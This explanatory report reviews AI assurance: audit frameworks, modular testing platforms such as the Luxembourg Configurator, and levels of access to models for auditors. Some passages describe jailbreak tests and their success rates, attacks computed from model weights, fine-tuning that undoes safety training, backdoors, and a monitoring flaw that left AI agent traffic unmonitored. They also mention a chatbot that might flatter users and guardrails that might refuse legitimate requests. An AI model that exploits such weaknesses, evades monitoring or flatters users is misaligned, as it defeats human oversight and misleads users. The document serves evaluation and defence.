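The trial on the document-tagging tool found that the project had problems from the start. One of the four employees interviewed said that the business had been eager to show it was doing something with AI, and that there was little evidence the tool was technically feasible. The team had not adequately consulted the tool's intended users. Its designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Users received the tool poorly during testing, and the firm never deployed it.

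Kim and colleagues conclude that when money is short, assurance may be most valuable at the beginning, while a team is still choosing which problem to solve. This is plausible, because stopping then costs little. But they examined the failure after it happened, when early warning signs are easy to find. Successful projects may also begin with an ambitious executive and too little consultation, and a study of failures alone can't show how many good projects an early assessment would have stopped.

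Six experts then gave their opinions of the framework: three from financial services, two lawyers from the car industry and a director of a non-profit. Most found it comprehensive and expected professionals to learn it easily. One considered it too general, and another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI. Three thought differences in assessors' skill and judgement, among other things, could cause errors. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. None of the six had used the framework, and they based their opinions on a presentation of about ten minutes. The researchers found them through their own contacts and referrals.

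The researchers describe their evidence as exploratory. It shows that two of the framework's designers could use it to draw out real complaints from staff, but not that other assessors would reach the same grades, that the recommendations would improve a system, or that the framework finds more than an experienced auditor would without it. The first trial was not an independent test, because the researchers used its interviews to design the maturity matrix and then revised the protocol after applying the matrix to the same tool. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsors a research centre that helped fund the work.

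Kim and colleagues say that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study in which organisations carry out the recommendations and researchers follow the results over time. A first step that needs far fewer resources would be to have two teams assess the same system separately and compare their 82 grades.

### A fixed procedure or freedom to explore

If those two teams disagreed, stricter instructions could help. A fixed procedure lets a city compare two housing tools because assessors ask the same questions about both. It also makes poor work easier to spot and leaves an assessor less room to favour a client. But it covers only the problems its writers thought of. The end user's remark about never learning the model's effects is useful mainly if the interviewer can skip the next scripted question and ask who does know the effects and why nobody passes that information on.

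Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards turn into box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for a lenient opinion and let auditors cut corners. AI also changes faster than standards bodies usually work. They would keep the general goals of an audit constant and let the practices change. This preserves the audit's purpose but can make results harder to compare. For example, the Swiss scheme cut its means of compliance for transparency and reliability from 256 to 158 between versions, so certificates issued under the two versions would be hard to compare.

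Setting a time limit creates a similar conflict. Charnock and colleagues note that a hard deadline can discourage evaluators from following an unexpected lead, while a review with no clear stopping rule can continue after it stops being useful. A sensible compromise is to agree on completion criteria and a maximum length.

Free exploration also produces false alarms. Suppose the housing tool treats everyone equally and an assessor compares 20 groups of applicants, using a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An assessor who publishes the striking result without mentioning the other 19 comparisons will mislead readers, even if unintentionally. The assessor should treat the result as a lead and test it again on applications that were not used to find it.

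An assessor can run the fixed tests first and set aside part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for following up unexpected results. The report should keep the two kinds of finding separate, because only the fixed tests support comparisons with other systems. If a second test confirms an unexpected result, a test for it can join the fixed list in the next round. Each addition makes new results harder to compare with earlier ones, so it helps to score the system on both the old and new lists for one round.

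## Testing platforms built from interchangeable parts

Scoring a system on both an old and a new list of tests is easy only if the assessor can separate the tests from the system and rerun them. This is often difficult because developers write their tests into the same software that trains and runs the model. Testing platforms are meant to solve this problem by dividing an assessment into parts that different people can supply and replace.

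### What makes a test modular

A test is modular if the test code and the system under test run in separate software environments and exchange data only through an interface that specifies what each side sends, so that anyone can replace one without changing the other. A software environment is everything a program needs to run, including particular versions of the operating system and libraries of ready-made code. For the triage assistant, the test might send a nurse's note and vital signs in a fixed format and receive a number from one to five. The same test would work on any rival product that accepts that format.

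Independent and reproducible testing is well established for safety-critical software. Pintz, Becker and Mock (2025) write in *A Modular AI Testing Framework for Trustworthy AI* that AI tests tend not to meet this standard, because developers usually integrate them tightly into the framework they use to build the system.

Suppose the triage company's engineers keep their accuracy test inside the program that trains the model. The test uses that program's function for cleaning patient records, which discards any record without a blood-pressure reading. Of 1,000 test records, 100 lack one. The assistant is right on 855 of the other 900, so the test reports 95% accuracy. But nurses in a busy department often skip the reading, and the assistant is right on only 60 of the 100 incomplete records. A test that sent all 1,000 records through the interface nurses use would report 91.5%. The engineers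 did not cheat, since discarding incomplete records is common in training, and an auditor who read only the test's own code would find nothing wrong with it.

The company could also change the embedded test's result by editing the cleaning function, without touching the test itself. To repeat the test, an outside auditor would have to install the whole training program, which the company might not allow. Even then, the auditor could not run the test on a competitor's product. If an upgrade to a shared library changed the score, it would be hard to tell whether the model or the test had changed.

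Separation also limits what a test can reveal. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (2023) proposes an early arrangement of this kind, in which a public AI office runs a server that puts questions to a developer's model after the developer has specified what input the model expects. The proposal acknowledges that auditors would need to observe how developers trained a model to verify that it discriminates through proxies, features such as a postcode that can stand in for ethnicity. Questions and answers alone would not be enough. Developers could widen the interface to expose the training process or the model's internals, but fewer products would then work with it.

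Nor does modularity make a test independent. A developer can run a perfectly modular test twenty times and publish the best result.

### From a plan to a demonstration

Pintz, Becker and Mock, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, had earlier designed a platform on which several parties could assess a system together. In *PARMA* (2024), they describe an architecture for model providers, auditors and developers of assessment tools. They derived it by analysing how these groups might collaborate and translating the results into technical requirements. The platform has to run tests automatically and reproducibly, accept different models and datasets, and let people add metrics and tools for particular risks.

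PARMA does not prescribe tools, data formats or infrastructure. Buscemi and colleagues, who built the Configurator, think PARMA has the right overall structure but leaves each organisation to work out the details. Two organisations that follow PARMA could therefore be unable to read each other's results.

The 2025 framework is closer to usable software. It provides a design pattern for testing workflows (chains of automated steps) and a template for one common kind of test, in which a program runs a model on a test dataset and computes a metric. Pintz and colleagues filled in the template for object detectors, which find things such as cars or pedestrians in images, and published the code on the AI-on-Demand platform, a European repository of AI resources.

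Object detectors are a convenient case because their interface is easy to state, taking an image and returning the positions of the objects found, and people can label the correct answers in advance. The template would be harder to fill in for a chatbot that holds long conversations, where many answers may be acceptable and each reply depends on the previous ones. The demonstration makes it credible that researchers can build tests this way, but further trials are needed to learn whether the template suits such systems and whether outsiders can use it without help.

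### An assessment in the Configurator, step by step

The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator is a larger attempt at the same problem. The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) and the University of Luxembourg developed it, and it became available as open-source software on 10 June 2026, according to the University of Luxembourg's *New open-source tool accelerates testing for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2026). Its makers designed it for regulatory sandboxes, but a company can also use it to assess its own system. An assessment has seven steps:

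1. *Describe the system.* A user fills in a questionnaire on the system's sector, its legal risk category, the people it affects and the qualities to assess. A large language model turns the answers into a standard profile, the AI System Card, which the user can correct.
2. *Consult the catalogue.* This is a library of tests, checklists and datasets. Users can filter it by the quality they want to examine, the type of system and the sector.
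3. *Select the tests.* The technical tester chooses them by hand in consultation with the provider. The competent authority can require a minimum set.
4. *Set up a view for each role.* Users decide which charts the engineers, lawyers, managers and officials will see, and what goes into each version of the report, such as a public summary or a file for the regulator.
5. *Run the tests.* The platform creates a testing environment for this one assessment, connects to the system under test and records the settings of each run.
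6. *Store the results.* Results from automated tests and human reviews go into one database in a common format. The parties see them on a shared dashboard, where they can add comments.
7. *Produce the reports.* A report generator fills in templates from the database. Some sections are compulsory, so that every group of readers gets a minimum of information.

During internal use, Buscemi and colleagues found that the language model in the first step sometimes assigned a system to the wrong sector or described the affected groups incompletely. They corrected these errors by hand but have not measured how often they occur. A hurried user might not notice them. If the card for the triage assistant omitted patients who don't speak the local language, the tester would have less reason to look for a test that covered them.

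Choosing tests by hand requires someone who knows both the system and the catalogue. In *Navigating the Landscape of AI Test Methods Using Taxonomy-Based Selection*, Pintz, Schmitz and colleagues (2025) propose choosing test methods systematically from a classification. They mention conflicts of interest between the parties as one reason the choice is difficult in independent assessments. A classification can help because an official who sees no test under "fairness" can ask why, but it doesn't determine who should make the final choice. The Configurator's makers also leave that question open.

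### Requirements, interfaces and plug-ins

Buscemi and colleagues list 11 requirements for a platform of this kind. They took them from the AI Act's articles on sandboxes, consultations with authorities and European testing initiatives, and their own experience as testers. The requirements fall into three groups:

| Purpose | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Fitting the assessment to the system | Tests and metrics chosen for each case; support for outside tools; a plug-in interface for new tests; installation wherever the data must stay |
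| Letting several parties work together | Views for different roles; controls on who can see what; automatic reports for different readers |
| Producing evidence that others can check | Open-source core software; a tamper-evident log; a shared data model with lasting storage; cybersecurity |

Some of the requirements can conflict. Installing the platform on a hospital supplier's computers can keep patient records private, but it gives the supplier control of the machines that produce the evidence. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability of the log, the storage and the security depends partly on where the platform runs.

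An earlier version of the list had 15 requirements. One of them, in *The Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025), was a register of accredited experts who could operate the tests, interpret the results and advise the provider. The list of 11 has no such register, so a provider with no specialist staff may get a well-organised report and still need to find someone to explain it.

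Most parts of the Configurator are replaceable, but two interfaces are meant to stay stable. The plug-in interface defines how a test connects to the platform, and the shared data model defines how the platform stores the test's results. A hospital could substitute its own dashboard if that dashboard could read the shared format. The makers can still revise the two interfaces in new versions.

These interfaces keep a test separate from the platform, but the Fraunhofer definition of modularity concerns keeping it separate from the system under test. A test could therefore follow the platform's rules and still share code with the system it examines. The Configurator's execution engine reduces this risk by connecting to the system from outside, but the platform also accepts results from tests run elsewhere. An auditor would have to check separately how those tests ran.

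A plug-in, which packages a test or checklist for the platform, must meet four conditions:

- It contains the functions that the platform's interface calls for.
- It defines how each of its outputs fits into the shared data model.
- It includes the templates and logic needed to present its results in a report.
- Its documentation follows a standard form.

The documentation must give the type, range and unit of every metric, and a formula where there is one. Without these details, a reader who found "toxicity: 0.12" in the database would not know whether 12% of answers were toxic or answers scored an average of 0.12 on some scale.

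Ten plug-ins met the conditions when Buscemi and colleagues described the platform. Five are for language models and cover bias, performance across languages, resistance to jailbreaks, the use of retrieved documents, and the safety of AI agents. The other five are for more traditional machine learning, such as classification and anomaly detection. For each plug-in, the researchers checked that the shared format could hold the results without losing information and that the dashboard could display them without special code.

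### A jailbreak score and a checklist in one record

The shared data model extends the *Structured Metrics Metamodel* (2018), a general standard for recording measurements from OMG, an industry consortium that writes software standards. The standard distinguishes four things that people often confuse. The *measurand* is the thing being measured, the *measure* is the method, the *measurement* is the resulting value, and the *observation* records the context, such as who took the measurement and when. The figure "1,000 lines", for example, means little until a reader knows that it counts lines of code and in which program.

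Values do not have to be numbers. The standard also allows qualitative ratings if they have an order, such as poor, fair and good. This lets a technical test and a review of company procedures use the same type of record. Buscemi and colleagues add fields for details of the AI system, the datasets, the test settings and the relevant legal requirements. Records for a hypothetical chatbot that screens job applicants might look like this:

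| Part of the record | Jailbreak test | Governance checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | The chatbot, version 2.4 | The company's procedure for overruling the chatbot |
| Measure | Share of 300 hostile prompts that draw a forbidden answer | Reviewer's grade on a four-step scale: absent, drafted, in use, in use and rehearsed |
| Measurement | 6% (18 prompts) | In use |
| Observation | Tester, date, test version, settings | Reviewer, date, documents read, staff interviewed |
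| Legal requirement | Robustness and cybersecurity | Human oversight |

An official can now see both results on one page, find out who produced them and check each against its own criterion. But the two results cannot meaningfully be combined into one score. Converting "in use", the third of four grades, to 75% and the jailbreak result to 94% resistance would give an average of 84.5%. That number would describe neither the chatbot nor the company, and it would imply that better paperwork can make up for a chatbot that gives forbidden answers.

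Buscemi and colleagues write that their data format lets people compare, combine and jointly report results from a fairness test and a governance checklist. There is a good case for reporting the results together, but combining them requires a reason for the weights, which a data format cannot provide. All ten plug-ins they checked appear to be automated tests, so the format's support for checklists is still mostly theoretical.

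### The pilot with an Italian data-protection assistant

The Configurator's makers tried part of it in a pilot run by EUSAiR, a project that helps EU countries prepare their sandboxes. EUSAiR's pilots ran from October 2025 to April 2026, according to the European Commission. The system tested was an Italian startup's assistant, which uses a large language model to draft data protection impact assessments. In these documents, an organisation examines the risks of a planned use of personal data. The assistant gathers the information through a structured conversation in English, French or Italian.

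A tester from LIST worked with the startup's product manager and one of its developers. The EUSAiR consortium supplied legal experts and played the role of the competent authority. The team used two plug-ins. One was StrongReject, an existing benchmark that checks whether a language model can be made to break its safety rules. The other, written for the pilot, tested how well the assistant completed impact assessments in different languages and with different underlying models.

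Buscemi and colleagues report that a "non-trivial proportion" of StrongReject's attacks on the assistant succeeded. The startup then added guardrails to block such attacks, and the assistant did noticeably better in a later run. The legal experts assessed the remaining risk. The platform stored their interpretation alongside the results and produced a report, which EUSAiR appended to its official exit report.

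The startup fixed a weakness during the pilot instead of after launch. This benefit came from running a suitable test and telling people who could act on the result, which a tester could also have done without a platform. The more specific evidence about interchangeable parts is that the database, dashboard and report generator handled results from two different tests without code changes, apart from the report template that every plug-in must supply.

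It is hard to judge how much safer the assistant became, because Buscemi and colleagues give no figures for either run and do not report the results of the second plug-in. They also do not mention trying attacks that the developers had not seen, so the guardrails may have worked mainly against the attacks in the benchmark. They do not say whether the assistant began to refuse legitimate requests, which matters because its users need to discuss medical records and data breaches.

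The tester ran both plug-ins outside the execution engine and imported the results. The pilot did not use the questionnaire or AI System Card, and it generated no audit logs. Buscemi and colleagues therefore present the pilot as evidence that the storage and reporting parts are feasible, not as confirmation of the whole design. The University of Luxembourg is less cautious in its press release, where it promises tamper-proof evidence for audits. In the current release, logging covers only two components, and people can use it to detect changes but not to prevent them.

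Participants with technical, legal and domain expertise also interpreted the same results differently. A shared record cannot remove such disagreements, but it ensures that everyone is discussing the same figures.

### What other tools leave out

Buscemi and colleagues compare the Configurator with several existing tools. The table summarises their view of four of them.

| Tool | What it does | What it leaves out |
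|---|---|---|
| MLflow | Records and traces experiments within one machine-learning project | Results from varied outside tools; parties with different rights and interests |
| HELM | Scores language models on qualities such as accuracy, fairness and toxicity under standard conditions | Tests from outside its own framework that suit a particular sector |
| AI Verify | Combines technical tests with checks on a company's procedures, and produces reports | A documented way to put results from any outside tool into a common format |
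| COMPL-AI | Translates the EU AI Act into 18 technical requirements and 27 benchmarks for language models | Other kinds of AI; a stable interface for other people's tests |

The criticism of AI Verify, a toolkit from Singapore, needs some qualification, because the toolkit is modular in much the same sense as the Configurator. Its own tests are plug-ins, and users can install others from third parties, as AI Verify Foundation's *Plugins* explains. A plug-in can contain a testing algorithm, an input form, a "widget" that displays results, and a report template. According to the foundation's *Plugin management*, users run the algorithm and save its results before a widget can put them into a report.

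In AI Verify, a widget receives the output of whichever algorithm it specifies, according to the AI Verify Foundation's developer guide, so a widget written for one fairness test may be unable to read the output of another. The guide also recommends specifying the version of any component from a different plug-in, because otherwise the software does not check it. Without that check, if an update to the algorithm changed what a score of 1 meant, an old widget could keep displaying the scores under the old label.

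The comparison also excludes Project Moonshot, the same foundation's separate toolkit for language models. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Moonshot combines benchmarks with red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. A company choosing between Singapore's tools and Luxembourg's would want to include it.

Buscemi and colleagues wrote the requirements and rated both their own tool and its competitors against them. They disclose this and describe their self-ratings as deliberately conservative. By their account, the pilot partly exercised three of the 11 requirements (support for outside tools, views for different roles, and reporting) and five not at all. The remaining three (the log, storage and security) depend partly on the hosting environment. Even with honest ratings, a tool designed to meet a list of requirements will tend to do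 better on it than tools designed for other purposes. A fairer comparison would have outsiders run the same assessment on each platform and record how much extra code they needed and what they could not do.

### A common format and different measures

*AgentAudit* (2026), which presents a framework for evaluating AI agents, argues that separating the evaluation from the agent makes benchmark results "directly comparable across different agent ecosystems". The framework's evaluation software reads only the execution trace, a record of what the agent did during a task, so it can apply one scoring method to agents built in different ways and rescore old traces when the method improves. Buscemi and colleagues more cautiously call a shared data model a precondition for combining findings across Europe.

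Separation removes some causes of spurious differences, such as a developer's own cleaning function, but a common format does not make two metrics measure the same thing. Suppose two plug-ins each send 200 hostile prompts to a chatbot and report an "attack success rate". The strict plug-in counts any answer that is not a refusal, while the lenient one counts only answers that contain usable harmful information. Chatbot X answers 30 of the prompts, but only 6 answers are usable, so it scores 15% on the strict test and 3% on the lenient one. If the database holds X's strict score of 15% and a lenient score of 5% for chatbot Y, Y looks three times safer. On the lenient test, the only one run on both chatbots, X is safer, with 3% against Y's 5%.

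Names can mislead in the same way. Buscemi and colleagues call StrongReject a test of resistance to prompt injection, although the title of its creators' paper refers to jailbreaks. Security specialists usually distinguish between a jailbreak, in which a user persuades the model to break its rules, and a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. An official who found "prompt injection: passed" in the database might believe that the data-protection assistant had resisted hidden instructions, even though nobody had tested it against them.

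The measurement standard addresses part of this problem. OMG wants definitions precise enough for another software maker to apply the same measure to the same thing and get the same value, allowing for uncertainty. But the standard also lets people exchange results with only a name and no definition, although this is not its main purpose. For AI, there is often no agreed definition to cite. LIST's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, written for the institute's earlier testing site, acknowledges that the measures used there have no commonly agreed formal definition.

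Combined scores make comparisons even harder. AgentAudit merges each agent's scores for capability, grounding, security and behaviour into one "Composite Trust Score", which may hide a weakness that the Carnegie Mellon framework's lowest-grade rule would reveal.

The Configurator's requirements also conflict at a more basic level, because they call for both tests tailored to each system and results that people can compare across assessments. More tailoring leaves fewer tests in common. Suppose a catalogue holds 100 tests and each assessment uses five. If assessors chose at random, two assessments would share an average of 5 × 5 / 100 = 0.25 tests, and most pairs would share none. Real assessors would choose similar tests for similar products, so the overlap would be larger, but assessments of two triage assistants could still share few tests if one team cared most about language and the other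 about age.

HELM takes the opposite approach and fixes its test conditions. This is a drawback for a hospital with unusual needs, but it makes ranking twenty language models much easier. Combining a fixed core with tailored tests would help here too, if an authority required the same core, in the same versions and with the same settings, for every product of a given kind. Where two tests already exist for the same quality, someone could run both on a range of systems to see how closely the scores agree. This would cost money, but without it a European database could contain thousands of results in the same format, very few of which could be validly compared.

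### Vetting contributed tests

The catalogue would need far more than ten plug-ins to cover the sectors and risks in the AI Act. Buscemi and colleagues plan to accept contributions in three tiers. The project team writes or maintains "Core" plug-ins. "Verified" plug-ins would stay in their authors' repositories and receive a badge after passing a published checklist. Anyone could register a "Community" plug-in, which would be labelled unverified. Only the Core tier operates so far, so the people who built the platform also approve all its tests.

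A plug-in may run close to confidential data and passwords, so someone must check that it is secure. Someone must also check that its documentation correctly describes what the test measures. Buscemi and colleagues consider both checks necessary for a badge. They are unsure whether an authority should also confirm a plug-in's claim that it addresses a particular article of the law, and which authority could do so. Without such confirmation, a company could contribute a fairness test that ignores age, label it as evidence of compliance, and then pass its own test.

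None of this shows that a test finds the faults it is supposed to find. One practical way to check this is to run the test on systems with known faults and on sound ones. Suppose a plug-in flags nine of ten faulty products and wrongly flags two of ten sound ones. If one product in 20 has the fault, among 1,000 products the plug-in will flag 45 of the 50 faulty ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so only 19% of its warnings will be right. It could still be useful for deciding which products to examine more closely, but a regulator should not withdraw a product on its evidence alone.

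A badge should also apply to one version of the code, because Verified plug-ins would remain in their authors' repositories and an author could change a threshold the day after approval. Proprietary plug-ins create another difficulty. Buscemi and colleagues argue that the core software must be open to inspection because a black box would undermine supervised testing, but they also plan to let organisations add private or proprietary tests to their own copies. An official could not learn how a secret test produced its score by inspecting the software around it.

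Putting a neutral body in control of a testing platform makes it harder for one company to tilt the tests in its favour. Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse PanEval* describes an open-source platform for evaluating general-purpose models. The platform is based on a framework from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and no single organisation controls the project's direction. But a project's community can still approve a poor test, particularly if most of its active members work for companies whose products must pass it.

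Singapore has also begun to vet testers, through AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* programme for third-party testing providers. A good tester can notice a plug-in that does not suit the system or a score that looks implausible, which an automated platform may miss. The tests would still need vetting, because even a competent tester has little time to examine the code of every plug-in. If the authorities of several countries shared the work of vetting tests and published their reasons for accepting or rejecting each version, a small country would not have to repeat it all.

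## Sharing confidential evidence and stating how far to trust the result

Even with a well-vetted test, an assessor can examine only what the developer gives them access to. An assessor who can only send prompts to a chatbot will learn how it responds, but not what was in its training data or who can use it without its filters. Each additional kind of access lets the assessor check more claims, but also increases the harm a leak could do to the developer.

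### What a developer can hand over

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before choosing each token, it assigns a probability to every possible one. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the intermediate values it computes while handling a request. A developer can give an assessor access to any of these, and to related records and people. The table uses a hypothetical chatbot whose developer says the chatbot will not help anyone make a weapon.

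| Access | A claim the assessor can check | A claim that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The chatbot refuses these 500 requests | No other wording would get an answer |
| Output probabilities | The model is very unlikely to give a particular forbidden answer | The model lacks the knowledge to give it |
| Weights and activations | Retraining on a few hundred examples does not restore dangerous abilities | Customers get the same model behind the same filters |
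| Training data and records | The developer removed a certain set of virology papers before training | The model cannot work out the same facts from other material |
| Internal documents | Managers saw the test results before they approved the release | Staff follow the written procedure |
| Staff interviews | The people on duty know what to do when a filter raises an alarm | The filter misses fewer than 1% of attempts |

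Output probabilities help assessors measure rare failures that are hard to find by asking the model questions. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries. An assessor who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), but if a million users each ask once, about 100 of them will get it. An assessor who can see the probabilities can calculate the one-in-10,000 rate directly by multiplying those of the answer's tokens. This works only for answers the assessor has thought to write down.

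Query access also varies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists options a developer can add, such as a "helpful-only" version of the model without the training to refuse, the ability to turn filters on or off, or access to the model's written reasoning. With these, an assessor can tell whether a chatbot is refusing to explain something or does not know it. Time also matters. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, which is usually too short to design a new test or repeat one that failed.

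### Whether queries are enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors cannot do a rigorous job with black-box access, which only lets them send queries. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, data, documents and the developer's own test results.

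A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones will cause trouble. They have missed jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) that typical test sets do not contain. A tester with the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a forbidden answer. Researchers used this method on models with public weights and found attacks that also worked on closed models, including some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

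Queries are also a poor way to detect knowledge and abilities that safety training suppresses. Researchers have almost entirely undone safety training by retraining models on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can retrain the model this way will find the suppressed abilities, which matter if someone steals the weights or if customers can retrain the model themselves. Queries have another weakness, because a developer who learns the auditor's questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

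Activations can sometimes provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by echoing their politics. Conversations can show only that it did not do so when tested. If an auditor searched the activations and could not tell conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot does not flatter users this way, because a model cannot adapt to a difference it does not represent. But the search might have missed the difference, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for it are imperfect.

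*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on queries. They yield concrete evidence about the specific system, work however the developer built it, are easy to repeat and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit and considers when an auditor needs more, which is compatible with calling them insufficient. The practical disagreement is over whether deeper access finds enough extra faults to justify the risk. Casper and colleagues support deeper access with research on attacks and model internals, not with audits of the same product done both with queries alone and with deeper access.

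Charnock and colleagues report that, during a three-week pilot at Anthropic, METR's evaluator found that changing a single setting made the company's monitoring software misclassify traffic from internal AI agents, which would probably have gone unmonitored as a result. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Questioning Claude could not have revealed it, but finding it did not require access to Claude's weights either. For claims about how a company controls its models, access to its ordinary systems and staff may be more useful than access to the model's internals.

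Developers' most serious objections to sharing confidential evidence concern theft, trade secrets and personal data. Google went furthest in 2021, when it told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters, and no one can recall the copy. At least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. With only partial access, a skilled user can still infer a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities. Casper and colleagues think a ban on sharing weights would be a poor rule, because a small subset is probably harmless, while certain combinations of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. They suggest letting developers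 object to particular requests and having someone else decide.

An assessor who spends weeks among a developer's engineers learns trade secrets, including how they solve problems, and cannot forget them when working for the next client. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) includes this tacit knowledge, along with the model weights, in the critical property at risk. But employees know more than assessors do, and rival companies regularly try to recruit them. An assessor who must wait a set period before joining a competitor could be a smaller risk than an employee.

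Training data and user conversations contain information about real people, and privacy law limits who may see some of it. Company lawyers therefore have to check documents before release, which takes time. Lawyers also worry that a court could order the company to hand over candid documents. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer might fear the same for an assessor's findings.

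These replies are good reasons for safeguards and for deciding access item by item, but weaker reasons to refuse access, because an assessor who needs to see how a company handles alarms does not need the model weights. Developers still choose who gets access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute while promising another institute "wide-ranging access".

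### Showing evidence without giving it away

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure arrangements can provide that access. It also notes that companies have not put in place all the arrangements that are possible.

Assessors also have confidential information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that many proposals protect the model's owner but let the owner watch the audit. A developer who has seen the test questions can train the next model on them, so a good arrangement has to keep each side's secrets from the other.

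| Arrangement | What it hides | What it proves | Main cost | Use on large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site reading by cleared assessors | Material from everyone outside the room | What those assessors saw on those days | Vetting, supervision and staff time | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Testing in the provider's environment | Weights from the assessor | How the supplied version behaves | Building a flexible interface | Routine for queries, less so for internals |
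| Role-based access rights | From each person, whatever their task does not require | Nothing alone; logs can show who opened what | Administration; a fragmented view | Anthropic has promised evaluators permissions like those of its own risk staff |
| Secure hardware | Weights from the assessor, tests from the developer | Which program ran, if the chip is sound | Specialised set-up; slow at scale | Small, non-production models |
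| Cryptographic proof | Weights from the assessor | That one fixed model produced a stated result | Heavy computation | Research on models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Automated summary | The original text | Little, unless someone checks the originals | Low, apart from checking | Still needs trials |

On-site reading has the longest history. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In US patent cases, experts read source code on a secured computer, may not remove copies, and sign in for every inspection. The method needs no new technology, and it lets assessors ask about what they find. When METR told Anthropic about a bug that left some AI agents unmonitored, the company fixed it within 24 hours. However, everyone else has to trust the account of the few people who had access.

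When testing takes place in the provider's environment, the weights stay on the provider's servers and the assessor sends instructions to run there. In one version, the assessor prepares the test using stand-ins. The maker of the triage assistant, for example, could supply a mock model and 50 invented patient records. The auditor would write and debug a test on these, and the company would then run it on the real model and real records. The auditor never sees a patient's file, but the company sees the test and controls the machine that runs it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on such tests without the auditor's consent. An auditor can also plant "canary" text, a unique phrase that a model would be very unlikely to produce unless someone had trained it on the test.

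Role-based rights give each account access only to what its holder needs, often for a limited time. The Configurator applies the same idea to results, with separate views for engineers, lawyers and officials. A fault can go unnoticed when the evidence for it is split between roles. One specialist might confirm that a weapons filter works, while another reads a list of customers with "special terms" and has no reason to know that the filter isn't applied to them. Someone, normally the lead assessor, has to be able to see both pieces of evidence.

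Secure hardware can keep the developer's model and the assessor's tests confidential from each other. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running. The developer loads the model, the assessor loads the tests, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues say the method must become significantly more efficient before it suits frontier models. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

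Zero-knowledge proofs replace much of that trust with mathematics. They let one party prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), from Peking University, describes how this could work for a language model:

1. The developer gives the auditor a commitment, a digital fingerprint that fits only one set of weights.
2. The auditor then chooses the test texts, too late for the developer to adjust the model to them.
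3. The developer runs the model on the texts and returns a score, with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

The basic score is the "loss", which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. If the auditor submits a request followed by a forbidden answer and scores only the answer, the loss indicates how likely the model is to give that answer. For a model with 13 billion parameters and texts of 512 tokens, the developer would need 131 seconds to produce a proof, and the auditor would need less than half a second to check it. These times cover only the benchmarked operations. If each text needed its own proof, proving 10,000 texts one after another would take about 15 days. Frontier models are probably many times larger, so their proofs would likely take longer.

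*NanoZK* (2026) has the related aim of proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. It proves each layer's computation separately and links the proofs. Its measurements are on components much smaller than a working chatbot's, and its figures for GPT-2, a model from 2019, are projections.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish such proofs, which would remove the need for a trusted auditor. The proofs would remove that need for checking the calculation, but someone still has to choose the texts and decide what score is acceptable. A proof about the committed weights also does not cover filters outside the model or show whether customers get those weights.

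Automated summaries suit documents that are too sensitive to hand over. A language model on the developer's computers can read an incident log and report what happened without naming customers or describing the attack. The summary may leave out a crucial detail, either through error or because the developer wrote the model's instructions. A cleared assessor can partly check the summaries by reading some of the originals. If 10 of 200 summaries are misleading, reading 40 randomly chosen originals gives about a 90% chance of catching at least one. Automated analysis can also go wrong when the assessor does hold the evidence. In the OpenAI investigation, METR and Redwood Research spent roughly $400,000 on analysis by AI agents that were often unreliable.

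### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much of this access the auditor had. The report should list what the auditor could do, because labels such as "white-box" and "grey-box" are not used consistently. Casper and colleagues count retraining a model on one's own data as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box.

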